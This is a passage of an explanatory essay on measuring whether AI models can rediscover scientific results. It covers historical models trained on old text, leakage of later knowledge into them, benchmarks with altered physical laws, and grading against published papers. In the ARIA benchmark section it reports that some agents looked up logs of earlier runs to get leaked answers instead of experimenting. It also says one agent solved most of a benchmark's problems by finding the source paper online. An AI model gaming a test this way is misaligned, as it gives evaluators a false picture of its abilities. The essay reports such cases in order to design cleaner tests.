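An experimenter can withhold a discovery by date by training a new model only on text from before the discovery, giving it the evidence that scientists had at the time, and checking whether it reaches the same result. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed such a test in February 2026. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI system on knowledge up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Albert Einstein's 1915 theory of gravity. He would consider a system that succeeded to be artificial general intelligence. Perrigo (2025), in *Demis Hassabis Is Preparing for AI’s Endgame*, reported an earlier version of the idea without a fixed cutoff date.

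The cutoff date determines how much the model has to rediscover. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity, which covers space, time and motion but not gravity, and had argued that gravity and acceleration have the same effects within a small region. Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time into a single geometry. A model with Hassabis's cutoff could learn all this from its training text, and would mainly have to find the equations that connect gravity to the curvature of that geometry. A model with a 1900 cutoff would have to find the earlier ideas too.

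An evaluator can calculate predictions from the model's theory of gravity or compare its equations with Einstein's, but a proof checker can't determine whether the theory is true. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 seconds of arc per century more than Newton's theory predicts (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). Astronomers knew this long before 1911, so a model could adjust its equations to fit. The bending of starlight by the Sun is a better check, because nobody measured it until 1919. General relativity predicts 1.75 seconds of arc for light that just grazes the Sun, about twice the figure Einstein had published in 1911.

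Telling a current model to ignore everything after 1911 would take much less compute than training a new one, but *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a paper on using historical models to study human behaviour, notes that such instructions do not reliably remove later knowledge. Unlearning also takes less compute, but it may only hide the result rather than remove it.

### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried a harder version of the challenge in 2026 with a project called Machina Mirabilis. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla then prompted it with descriptions of evidence about black-body radiation (the light that hot objects give off), the photoelectric effect and relativity, to see whether it would arrive at the physics of the next two decades.

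In the photoelectric effect, light knocks electrons out of a metal. Brighter light releases more electrons but does not make them faster, while higher-frequency light makes them faster. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers energy in packets of size hf, where f is the frequency and h is a constant. An electron that uses energy W to leave the metal then has at most hf − W left.

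GPT-1900 once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, according to a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a report in Nature (张, 2026, *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*). This resembles Einstein's idea but lacks the link between energy and frequency that explains the experiment. Isaac Newton had described light as a stream of particles about two centuries before the cutoff, so the model may have been reproducing an old theory.

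Most attempts failed. Zhang reports that the model could write plausible physics but was usually imitating the phrases of historical texts without grasping how the phenomena were related.

These failures reveal little about language models in general, because GPT-1900 is so weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that it got 23.9% right on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, most with four answer choices. That is about what guessing would get. Some of the questions may be unfamiliar to a model from 1900, but a model this bad at school science would almost certainly fail to discover relativity, even if a larger one could.

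Zahavy (2026) argues in *LLMs can't jump* that the main obstacle is abduction, inventing a new hypothesis to explain the facts, rather than size. On this view, Einstein needed abduction to reach general relativity because there were too few observations to infer the theory from patterns in the data, and nobody could deduce its axioms, since deduction starts from axioms. Zahavy considers language models structurally incapable of abduction. The dispute is over whether a model can learn to invent explanations by reading how scientists have done so. A success by a model with clean training data would refute Zahavy's argument, but a failure by GPT-1900 hardly supports it.

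Some evidence for Zahavy's view comes from simulated data, which historical texts also can't contaminate. 张 describes an experiment in which Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues gave an AI model many virtual planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model produced a different law for each system, and all of them were wrong. But it was a specialised model of orbits, so the result may not apply to a model trained on a large collection of physics texts.

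### Prompts that give away part of the answer

Hla also gave the model a thought experiment about a lift. A person inside a closed lift cannot tell whether the pull towards the floor comes from gravity or from the lift accelerating upwards. This illustrates the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, which Einstein first published in 1907, after the model's cutoff. The prompt therefore supplied a later step towards general relativity.

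A prompt reveals even more of the answer if it lists the assumptions to reject. In 1900, most physicists believed that light travels through a medium called the ether and that time passes at the same rate for everyone. Experiments had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. Hendrik Lorentz explained this by supposing that objects shrink in the direction of their motion, which let him keep the ether. Einstein dropped both assumptions. A model told to explain the experiments without either assumption has been given the step that Lorentz did not take, and much of the remaining work is algebra.

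Suppose a physicist in 1900 could have doubted any of ten assumptions, and exactly two of them were wrong. The physicist would have had 45 pairs to consider, but the prompt would give the model the right one.

A prompt that contains only facts can also help the model too much, because the choice of facts can reveal which puzzling results mattered, and nobody knew that in 1900. An experimenter can reduce this help by including other unsolved problems of the period. As a control, the experimenter can also tell the model to reject an assumption that was sound. If the model builds a theory on that rejection just as readily, its agreement with Einstein when told to reject an unsound assumption is weak evidence of insight.

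### talkie and the Python test

In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented a larger historical model in *Introducing talkie*. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because works from that year had just entered the public domain in the United States.

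They also trained a "modern twin" on web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of computing. The twin did better on standard tests, but removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. The two models performed similarly on basic language and number tasks. In the software's documentation, talkie-lm, the project's GitHub account, notes that the comparison does not isolate the effect of the text's date, because the two text collections also cover different subjects.

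To test generalisation, the team gave the HumanEval programming problems to historical and modern models of several sizes. Python did not exist until 1991, so each prompt included a few Python functions as examples. The models had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct.

In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, so that "a" becomes "f". The model had to write the decoding function. talkie correctly copied the encoding function and changed "+ 5" to "− 5". All the correct programs from the historical models were either one line long, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example. The historical models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size.

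This test combines training data that should not contain the answer with a mechanical verifier. The program either passes its tests or fails, so nobody has to judge whether a remark about pulses comes close enough to quantum theory. The team takes the decoding example as a sign that talkie understands inverse functions, but talkie had 100 attempts, which weakens that evidence. If random small edits to the encoding function gave the right program 2% of the time, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Comparing talkie's success rate per attempt with the rate for random edits would be more informative.

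The gap between the historical and modern models is also hard to interpret, because the modern ones may have recalled some HumanEval solutions.

### How later text reaches the model

When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several laws from 1933 onwards. Roosevelt was governor of New York in 1930, so talkie could have guessed his name, but not the titles of the laws. The model also had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany after the Second World War. This temporal leakage happened even though Levine and colleagues had used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases.

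Wrong dates are one way that later text gets into the training data. Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. They filtered their largest source by the main date in each library record. For a book, this is the year of printing, but for a journal or an annual report it may be the year the series began. The model could still state that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and the team found a likely source in *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that started in 1882. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, probably from a congressional journal that started in 1789.

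A book with the right date can still include a later introduction or footnote, and transcription can also add modern material. All text from 1930 and before has to be transcribed from physical pages, and conventional software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, models trained on such transcriptions achieved 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer transcription systems, which use AI models trained on modern images and text, are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts. For example, such a system might fill in a garbled sentence from an 1890s physics paper with physics discovered later.

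Further leaks can occur after pretraining, when developers train the model to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The talkie team took its first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works. But it then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The team acknowledges that modern feedback inevitably affects the model's behaviour. After this kind of training, an earlier version of talkie wrote in the style of web lists.

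A judge can transfer knowledge to a model without writing any text for it to copy. Suppose the model offers several explanations of black-body radiation and the judge rates highest the one that sounds most like quantum theory. Training then makes such explanations more likely, even though the training data contains no document about quantum theory. GPT-1900 had more direct exposure to modern knowledge because, according to Luo and colleagues, its instruction training used answers that modern language models had written freely. Those answers may have contributed to its remark about pulses of light.

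The TypewriterLM team restricted the vocabulary of the answers used in instruction training. Every word in an answer had to come from a given old passage or from a short list of common words such as "the" and "this", allowing for small changes such as different word endings. This keeps out modern terms, though old words can still express a new idea. The training data was also not completely separated from modern text, because Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand answers.

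The restriction may have made TypewriterLM less useful. Its better version has more than twice as many parameters as GPT-1900 but beat it in only 46.5% of paired comparisons on 376 prompts.

### Measuring leakage

An experimenter can look for leaks by measuring how well a model predicts descriptions of historical events. If a model gives a description of B bytes the probability P, its surprise in bits per byte is

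−log₂(P) / B.

A 100-byte description with probability 2⁻¹⁶⁰ therefore scores 1.6. Luo and colleagues took 2,344 events from Wikipedia, and talkie's average score was 1.138 for events before its cutoff and 1.605 for later ones. The cutoff clearly affected the scores, but a few leaked events might not noticeably change an average.

The team therefore also tested the models' recall of 1,744 of the events. One version of TypewriterLM gave the right year and some further correct detail for 6.2% of the events up to its cutoff, but for only 0.1% of the later ones, or about one event in 1,168. The second figure is weak evidence that little had leaked, because the model recalled so few of the events up to its cutoff. If it recalls leaked events at the same rate, one recalled event suggests that about 16 had leaked (1 / 0.062). An estimate from a single case is very rough, but it shows why a weak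 model can appear less contaminated than it is.

In a rediscovery experiment, the evaluator needs to know whether the target result leaked into the model's training text. Levine and colleagues suggest several later results as targets, including Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. The text about Roosevelt's laws that leaked into talkie's training data does not spoil a test on Turing's paper, but one misdated mathematics journal could. The developers of a historical model can at least search their own training text for the target and its forget-closure.

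### Clean data and capability

The table compares three historical models with two modern ones, using accuracy figures from Luo and colleagues. HellaSwag is a test of common sense in which the model picks which of four endings best continues a short description. Guessing would score about 25% on both tests.

| Model | Latest training text | Parameters | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
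| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 23.9% | 32.3% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 51.6% | 65.9% |

On HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, talkie only matches GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters. Modern wording accounts for part of the gap between talkie and newer models. The team selected questions on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, and had Claude rewrite some of them in the style of the 1800s. On the rewritten questions, Qwen3-4B's score fell to 54.0%, close to talkie's 52.3%. But rediscovering general relativity would take much more than common sense, and talkie remains far behind Qwen3-4B on the science questions.

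More text would help, but the supply is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of pre-1931 text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. They hoped to release an intermediate, GPT-3-level model in the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* still listed talkie among the largest historical models. Even the trillion-token model would be far weaker than current systems, so its failure to rediscover something would be poor evidence about what they can do.

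Hassabis's 1911 cutoff makes the shortage worse. TypewriterLM's collection, which extends to 1913, has about a fifth as many tokens as talkie's. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's collection, though many of its books deal with science. Both collections are almost entirely in English, but Einstein, Max Planck and Minkowski published their main work in German. A model that fails to reach general relativity from such a collection may have lacked the relevant papers.

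A later cutoff would ease the shortage. A model with a 2015 cutoff could learn from far more text, including much of modern mathematics, and experimenters could still test it on a decade of later theorems. Researchers in finance have trained models with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024, the largest with 4 billion parameters. But recent text is still hard to date cleanly, and Luo and colleagues note that even the stated cutoffs of ordinary language models often differ from the real ones.

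## What if the answer is changed instead of removed?

It is hard to remove an answer from a model or its training text, and to confirm that nothing is left. An experimenter can instead change the problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. The model then fails if it repeats that answer, but can still succeed by working from the evidence.

### A force law with a changed exponent

Newton's law of gravity gives the force between two masses as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where r is the distance between them and G is a constant. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) alters well-known laws like this one to create 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such change, in which r² becomes r^1.5.

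Suppose that an AI agent in a simulated world measures a force of 80 units between two masses at a distance of 1, and 10 units at a distance of 4. An agent that relies on Newton's law can choose G to fit the first measurement, but it will then predict 80/16 = 5 units for the second, half the true value. At a distance of 100, its prediction is ten times too small. An agent that works from the data can calculate the exponent directly:

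log(80/10) / log(4/1) = 1.5.

Changing the law also changes its consequences. Under Newton's law, a planet whose circular orbit is four times as wide takes 8 times as long to complete it. Under the altered law it takes about 5.7 times as long, so an agent that applies Kepler's rule from memory will get the orbital period wrong too.

When the law is altered, an agent that only recalls the original gets the answer wrong, so a correct answer is good evidence that the agent used the data. With an unaltered law, a correct answer is at least as likely to come from recall as from derivation.

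### Where the correct answer comes from

Real gravity does not follow the altered law, so no laboratory can supply the measurements. The examiner needs a simulator, a program that calculates what would happen in the altered world. For arithmetic with altered rules, a generator can produce the questions and answers together. The examiner knows the right answer because they chose the law or rules before the test. If that choice is new, or random among many possibilities, the model could not have read the answer anywhere.

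A grader still has to recognize that r^1.5 and √(r³) are the same answer. *NewtonBench* judges success mainly by whether the agent's formula is mathematically equivalent to the true law, according to *Model Discovery Agent* (2026). A simulator can also test the formula on inputs the agent has not seen. But a long polynomial can closely match the true law over the tested range without being equivalent to it, so some benchmarks report both equivalence and accuracy on unseen inputs.

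An altered law stays out of the training data only while it is secret or new, so some experimenters keep their worlds private and others generate new ones for each test.

### Rearranged equations and missing names

Some benchmarks make recall harder without changing the law. In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) took physics equations from Richard Feynman's lectures and solved them for a different variable. For gravity, a task might be to find distance as a function of force. They excluded problems that a language model could solve without any data, which left 111. Another 128 problems combined familiar terms with invented ones. For example, the equation for the speed of a chemical reaction might include the usual term −kA, where A is a concentration, and an unfamiliar one such as kA²/(1 + βA⁴).

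The best method found the right form for 31.5% of the rearranged equations. On the problems with invented terms, the best results ranged from 9.9% in physics to 28.1% in materials science. These scores come from small or old models such as GPT-4o-mini, so they are more useful for comparing problems than for judging current ability. Models did worse on rearranged equations than on the originals even when the formulas were equally long, which suggests they had memorized the usual forms. But a model can still solve a rearranged problem by recalling the original and doing some algebra.

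In *PHYSGYM*, Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025) varied how much the agent was told about 97 simulated physics problems. An agent that sees variables called "length" and "gravity" in a pendulum experiment can recall the formula, so the team removed such clues in stages. The agent could run up to 100 experiments per problem.

| What the agent was given | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
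|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the set-up, and the meaning and name of each variable | 66.0% | 62.9% | 22.7% |
| Meanings and names only | 49.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| Names only | 36.1% | 32.0% | 21.7% |
| Labels such as var_1 | 30.9% | 27.8% | 12.4% |

The drop measures more than recall, because a full description also lets an agent derive the equation from known physics. Anonymous labels don't rule out recall either, since an agent may still recognise a familiar formula once the data begin to resemble one. A model also solved some problems when given less information but failed them when given more.

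### Altered laws and current models

A more direct test compares the same model on a real law and on an altered version of it. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) did this for 20 classic laws and for 24 sets of relations from papers published between April and September 2026. The alterations changed coefficients and exponents, added nonlinear terms, and made variables interact. In one condition, the agent received four observations and had to find the exact formula. In another, it also received the original and altered formulas and had to determine which one held. The table gives success rates for the classic laws.

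| Model | Choose, original law | Choose, altered law | Discover, original law | Discover, altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 91.7% | 48.3% | 53.3% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90.0% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.3% | 96.7% | 65.0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.7% | 88.3% | 66.7% | 0% |

All nine models in the study scored zero when asked to discover altered versions of classic laws from four observations. The team suggests that familiar knowledge may keep models from accepting the altered relations. That fits the weaker models, which often chose the original law although the data contradicted it, but not GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra, which chose the altered law about as reliably as the original. Their difficulty was coming up with the altered formula themselves.

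The altered formulas are probably also harder. The recent papers came out after the models' stated knowledge cutoffs, so the models should not have memorized those relations. Astra's success rate still fell from 20.8% on the originals to 9.7% on the altered versions. When Astra could choose its own experiments, it found 16.7% of the altered versions.

The exact-formula standard is strict. Given eight observations, Astra made predictions within the permitted error in 65.3% of attempts on the altered recent relations. In nearly half of its failures, it had not recovered the exact equation, and the team notes that strong models tend to fit polynomials to the data. The simulators have no measurement noise, which makes the task easier than real research.

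To look more closely at the role of memory, Huang and colleagues collected 118 problems from active research and added new structure to a published equation in each. In one case, they extended a formula for earthquake shaking with a term for the energy the ground absorbs over distance. Before the test, they asked fourteen models to write the published equations given only a list of the variables. All fourteen could do this for 11 problems, and none could for 46.

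In the altered worlds, remembering the original law helped the models recover the published part of the equation but made little difference to whether they found the rest. They recovered at least the published part 92% of the time on the 11 well-remembered problems and 61% of the time on the 46 that no model remembered. They found the complete altered law only 12–13% of the time, however well they remembered the original. On a problem based on the Beer–Lambert law, which relates the light a solution absorbs to its concentration, all fourteen models recovered the familiar part and none found the rest. GPT-6 did much better than average, finding the complete law 42% of the time overall and 39% of the time on the 46 unremembered problems.

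### Worlds with invented laws

Changing an exponent leaves most of the original law intact. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoverPhysics*, object that earlier tests of this kind tell the agent which variables matter and keep the familiar form of the law. Their 22 simulated worlds include invisible particles, extra dimensions and forces that change over time. The agent releases test particles, watches how they move, then submits both a program that predicts their motion and a written explanation. To pass, it needs accurate predictions and a nearly complete explanation. A language model grades the explanation against a human-written rubric.

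Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and 50% within five, while GPT-5.5 passed 22% and 36%. GPT-5.5 made more accurate predictions, but Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on one kind of law early and then adjust the numbers. Both models usually failed in worlds with a hidden feature, such as invisible particles.

In *An AI Scientist Benchmark*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026), of the British research funding agency ARIA, went beyond physics. They built five virtual worlds that mimic chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and systems of cause and effect. Each world has about five rules, all unlike those on Earth. An agent called Albert has up to 24 hours to propose hypotheses and test them with three to six simulated instruments.

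With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five chemistry rules, and with Gemini 3.5 Flash it found two. It found every causal relationship with Gemini and missed one with GPT-5.5. In ecology, physics and genetics, it found at most three of the five rules with either model. These scores are generous, because they come from the best of three runs and the scoring doesn't penalize wrong rules.

ARIA keeps the rules secret so that they do not enter training data, but in early runs answers leaked through the logs of previous attempts. Some agents looked for these logs instead of doing new experiments, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate the runs from each other.

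### Arithmetic with new rules

An experimenter cannot make a theorem false, but can change what its symbols mean. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) generates arithmetic questions under nine altered rules. One rule adds a constant to every result, so that 123 + 10 might equal 138. Another reverses the digits of each number and of the result, so that 123 + 10 becomes 321 + 1 = 322 and the answer is 223. A random seed determines the questions and the details of the rules, so an evaluator can produce a new test at any time, and the program computes the answers.

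The model either receives the rule or has to infer it from solved examples. With no rule and no examples, GPT-5 got 19.8% of the problems right, because ordinary arithmetic sometimes gives the correct answer by coincidence. For instance, 2 + 2 is still 4 if "+" means multiplication. GPT-5's accuracy rose to 73.7% with eight examples and 87.7% with 512.

A few examples may fit several rules, so a model can give a reasonable answer that doesn't match the answer key. When the team also accepted answers from any rule that fitted the examples, GPT-5's score with one example rose by 59 percentage points. With 16 or more examples, the correction made almost no difference.

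The experiment also included a control that replaced the operators with letters, so that 5 + 4 became 5 A 4. Qwen2.5 72B got 96.4% right in this control, compared with about 29% with eight examples when "+" stood for a different operation. The model could easily learn what a new symbol meant, but often failed to set aside the usual meaning of an old one.

### Sensible use of prior knowledge

That result supports an objection to the whole approach. In the real world, a physicist whose measurements disagree with Newton's law should first suspect the measurements. An agent that shows the same good judgement in an altered world may score low on the test, and its score is then a poor measure of its ability to discover anything.

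The objection is strong when the agent has little data or does not know that the laws may have changed, but it weakens quickly as data accumulate. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of Newton's law, and each independent measurement is ten times as probable under the altered law. After three measurements the odds are even, and after six they are 1,000 to 1 against Newton's law. An agent that still insists on Newton's law after twenty such measurements is reasoning badly, even if it started out much more confident.

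Experimenters can also make the test fairer by telling the agent at the outset that the laws of physics may differ from ours, as Wiemann and colleagues do. A benchmark should then include some worlds where nothing has changed, since an agent could otherwise learn to reject familiar laws automatically. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026), fourteen of the basic scenes change one physical law each, and a fifteenth has ordinary physics and a grey tile that does nothing.

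Another solution is to test the agent in an invented world, where it has no prior knowledge to override. *Numberwang*, an online post about a small pilot experiment, proposes randomly generating such worlds with made-up names. An agent might find, for example, that "splorficating" a "zorple" doubles its "zibblosity". This removes useful knowledge as well as misleading knowledge, though, and real scientists usually start with some.

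### Changes that are too small

If the change is small, a model can still use most of what it remembers. An agent in the world with r^1.5 may assume from the start that the force has the form

F = k × m₁ᵃ × m₂ᵇ / rᵖ.

Taking logarithms turns this into a linear equation with four unknowns, so four well-chosen, noise-free measurements are enough to solve it. The agent has then derived the exponent, but it remembered the idea that force depends on masses and distance in this way, which was much of Newton's achievement.

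*Numberwang* reports a possible case. Models had to find hidden rules about lists of numbers, and one rule was a variant of the Collatz procedure with 5n + 1 in place of 3n + 1. This rule was easier to find than expected, possibly because the training data contain many descriptions of the original. Altered algorithm problems have the same weakness. If the length of a route is redefined as the length of its longest link, Dijkstra's method still works once a maximum replaces the sum.

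Larger changes reduce the help a model gets from remembering the original answer, but they also make the problem harder in other ways, so a failure is more difficult to interpret. It is better to grade the familiar and new parts of a law separately, as Huang and colleagues did.

### The depth of invented laws

Even a completely new law may be a poor substitute for a real discovery. General relativity changed what physicists meant by space and time, whereas an invented world usually has a few rules that a person wrote quickly or a program assembled at random. The agent can also safely assume that an answer exists, that it is fairly short and that the available instruments are enough to find it, while scientists often can't assume any of this.

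Wiemann and colleagues acknowledge that their worlds are designed and not genuinely novel. Still, the hidden particles require the agent to propose something it cannot see, which is closer to real theorising than fitting an exponent. The researchers also had to design each world and write its rubric by hand, so deeper worlds take a lot of work to make.

Using language models to invent the laws is cheaper but can bias the test. GPT-4o proposed the unfamiliar terms in *LLM-SRBench*, and AI agents proposed the altered equations for Huang and colleagues. A term that one model is likely to propose may be among the first that another model tries. Rowstron and Chadha worry that such worlds could be "rigged in the models' favour". An experimenter could check for this bias by comparing scores on human-written and model-written laws.

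An agent's success in an altered world is therefore good evidence that it can find that kind of law from experiments, but weaker evidence that it could have found Newton's law or relativity. An agent that fails to find an arbitrary combination of terms might also still discover a real law, because real laws often fit with the rest of physics, which can guide the search.

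## How is rediscovery graded in empirical research, where nothing can be proved?

Questions such as how a language model handles a long document can only be answered by experiment, so a proof checker cannot settle them. Evaluators also cannot look up the governing rules, as they can in an altered world whose laws somebody wrote. They usually use a published paper as the answer key instead. They withhold the paper's findings, give an AI agent the question it investigated, let the agent run its own experiments, and compare the agent's conclusions with the paper's.

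Comparing an agent's conclusion with a published paper's is a weaker test than running a proof checker. The paper can be wrong, or right only for the models and data it used. It may also have been in the agent's training data. Two correct conclusions rarely use the same words, so somebody has to decide whether they match.

### How FIRE-Bench makes a task from a paper

For *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) made 30 tasks from 30 papers about the behaviour of language models. GPT-5 Pro arranged each paper as a tree. The root is the broad question, the branches are narrower questions, and each leaf is one experiment whose result appears in a figure or table. The team chose a leaf with a main result and gave the agent the question one level above it, because an agent given the leaf itself would only have had to carry out instructions. They also told it which data and models to use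 and how to measure performance, but not how the original researchers had designed the experiment or what they had concluded.

In one task, the agent has to find out how a model's accuracy depends on where the relevant information appears in its input. *Lost in the Middle*, the 2024 paper on long inputs that the task comes from, found a U-shape, with accuracy highest when the relevant document is at the start or the end and lowest in the middle. One agent tried 20 positions, with 200 questions for each. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 53.4% correctly when the document was in the first five positions, 42.7% in the middle five and 45.1% in the last five.

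To score an agent, GPT-5.2 splits its conclusion and the paper's findings into single claims, then judges which of the agent's claims follow from the paper's. Precision P is the share of the agent's claims that match, and recall R (in the statistical sense) is the share of the paper's claims that the agent found. The score combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

If the paper makes three claims and the agent makes four, two of which match the paper's, then precision is 0.5, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57, or 57 on the benchmark's scale of 0 to 100.

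The best agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 46.7. Most of the experiments were run in August 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to current agents. Results also varied greatly between runs. On one task, Claude Code averaged 66.7 over three runs with a standard deviation of 47.1, which is what two perfect runs and one complete failure would give.

Agents did best when the right experiment was fairly obvious. OpenAI's Codex averaged 91.7 on *Lost in the Middle*, but Claude Code scored zero on a task about whether GPT-3.5 predicts higher medical costs for some racial groups. The human researchers had removed every sign of race from patients' notes before adding back a single label. According to Wang and colleagues, the agents added labels to notes that still contained other clues.

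### Papers from before and after the cutoff

*Lost in the Middle* is a well-known paper, so an agent that simply recalled its findings would also score highly. Wang and colleagues reply that an agent that has read the paper must still write code, run it and draw conclusions from the output. This is less of a safeguard than it seems, because the score depends only on the final conclusions. In the run described above, the agent calculated that the recovery of 2.4 percentage points at the end of the input was not statistically significant. An agent that remembered the U-shape would have a reason to report the recovery anyway, while a careful agent that had never seen the paper might leave it out and lose a point.

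The team also compared scores on papers from before and after each model's knowledge cutoff. The table gives the average F1, with the number of tasks in brackets.

| Difficulty | o4-mini, before cutoff | o4-mini, after cutoff | GPT-5, before cutoff | GPT-5, after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 58.9 (2) | 42.1 (5) | 62.3 (6) | 61.6 (1) |
| Medium | 31.9 (5) | 33.6 (8) | 44.5 (7) | 23.1 (6) |
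| Hard | 15.4 (2) | 24.8 (8) | 22.6 (5) | 31.0 (5) |

The older papers score higher in three of the six comparisons and lower in the other three. Wang and colleagues conclude that there is no strong sign of contamination, but add that this does not prove its absence.

The check is too small to support a stronger conclusion. On medium tasks, GPT-5 scored 21.4 points higher for older papers than for newer ones. The reported spread of scores suggests a standard error of about 11 points for that gap, so the true advantage could be anywhere from zero to more than 40 points. GPT-5's result for easy papers after the cutoff comes from a single task. The check could easily miss a ten-point effect, which would be large compared with an average score of 38.

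### Finding the paper during the test

An agent with web access can also find the source paper while it works. This search-time contamination can affect even a model whose training cutoff is years before the paper. The risk is high in this kind of test because the question comes from the paper. An agent that searches for "model accuracy" and "position of relevant information" will probably find *Lost in the Middle* among the first results, with its main finding in the abstract. The best agent in *OpenFrontiers* solved most of its problems this way.

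FIRE-Bench let agents use the web. An earlier benchmark had blocked particular pages, but Wang and colleagues could not impose a block on commercial agents. They inspected the agents' logs instead and found that the agents had followed the instructions and designed their own experiments. Their comparison of papers from before and after the cutoff depends on this inspection, because if agents had looked up both groups of papers, the scores would have been similar even with heavy contamination.

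Unlike exposure in training, a search leaves traces that an evaluator can read, if the log includes the search results as well as the pages the agent opened. But FIRE-Bench's logs often run to thousands of lines, and the finding can appear in blog posts and later papers as well as in the original paper. Outsiders often cannot check at all, because only 38% of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

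Blocking the paper's own page leaves other pages that repeat its findings accessible. Cutting off the internet is safer, but it also removes the literature that a researcher would normally consult. *IdeaScientist* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise. Its agents propose methods for research problems taken from papers published in 2026, and can search a large offline library, but only for papers from before 1 January 2026. This prevents an agent from looking up the answer, but it doesn't affect what the underlying model learned in training.

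### Station and its three source papers

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) disabled web access and set broader questions. In their system, Station, six agents built on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic choose their own research directions, run experiments and read each other's papers. A supervising agent discourages them from abandoning a direction too early. Each agent must periodically stop and review its work from the viewpoint of a human expert. A final agent then writes a report of about 8,000 words.

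Du and Chung chose three papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and called each an "oracle paper". Before any runs, they divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts. A part counts as recovered only if the system's report states it and gives evidence for it. On average, Station recovered 62.7% of the parts, Codex Multiagent-v2 recovered 15.4%, and AI Scientist-v2 recovered between 14.4% and 20.6%, depending on the model it used. The other two systems had at least about as much time for experiments as Station.

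The models' stated cutoffs range from January 2025 to January 2026. The planning paper appeared in April 2025, so a model with a late cutoff may have been trained on the published version. The other two appeared at the 2026 conference, after all the cutoffs. But ICLR posts submissions online for review in the autumn before each conference, so earlier versions of both were probably available by late 2025.

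| Subject of the source paper | Conference | Probably online from | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a program that plays a box-pushing game | 2025 | Autumn 2024 | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Simple structure in language models' outputs | 2026 | Autumn 2025 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent neural networks | 2026 | Autumn 2025 | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0–11.1% |

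All the models may therefore have seen some version of the planning paper, and any with a cutoff near January 2026 may have seen all three, so dates alone do not rule out recall on any of the tasks. Station did best on the paper that had been available longest, but three papers on different subjects are too few to show a trend.

Du and Chung acknowledge the possible exposure but argue that it cannot explain Station's results. The other systems used some of the same models and recovered far less, and the models failed to give most of the findings when asked directly. This is good evidence against simple recitation but weaker evidence against partial memory, which might help an agent choose a promising experiment even if it cannot state the result. Station may encourage agents to draw on such memory, since two of the prompts for its periodic reviews include the instruction "Recall a human researcher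 solving a problem similar to the research task". Removing both the reviews and the supervisor lowered the score on the planning task from 75.8% to 57.9%, still far above the other systems, so these prompts cannot account for most of Station's lead.

The questions also hint at the answers. The agents had to find out whether the game-playing program forms internal plans "and how these plans guide" its behaviour, wording that suggests it does. Chung is also an author of the planning paper, so someone who knew the answer helped set up the task.

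### Questions without a source paper

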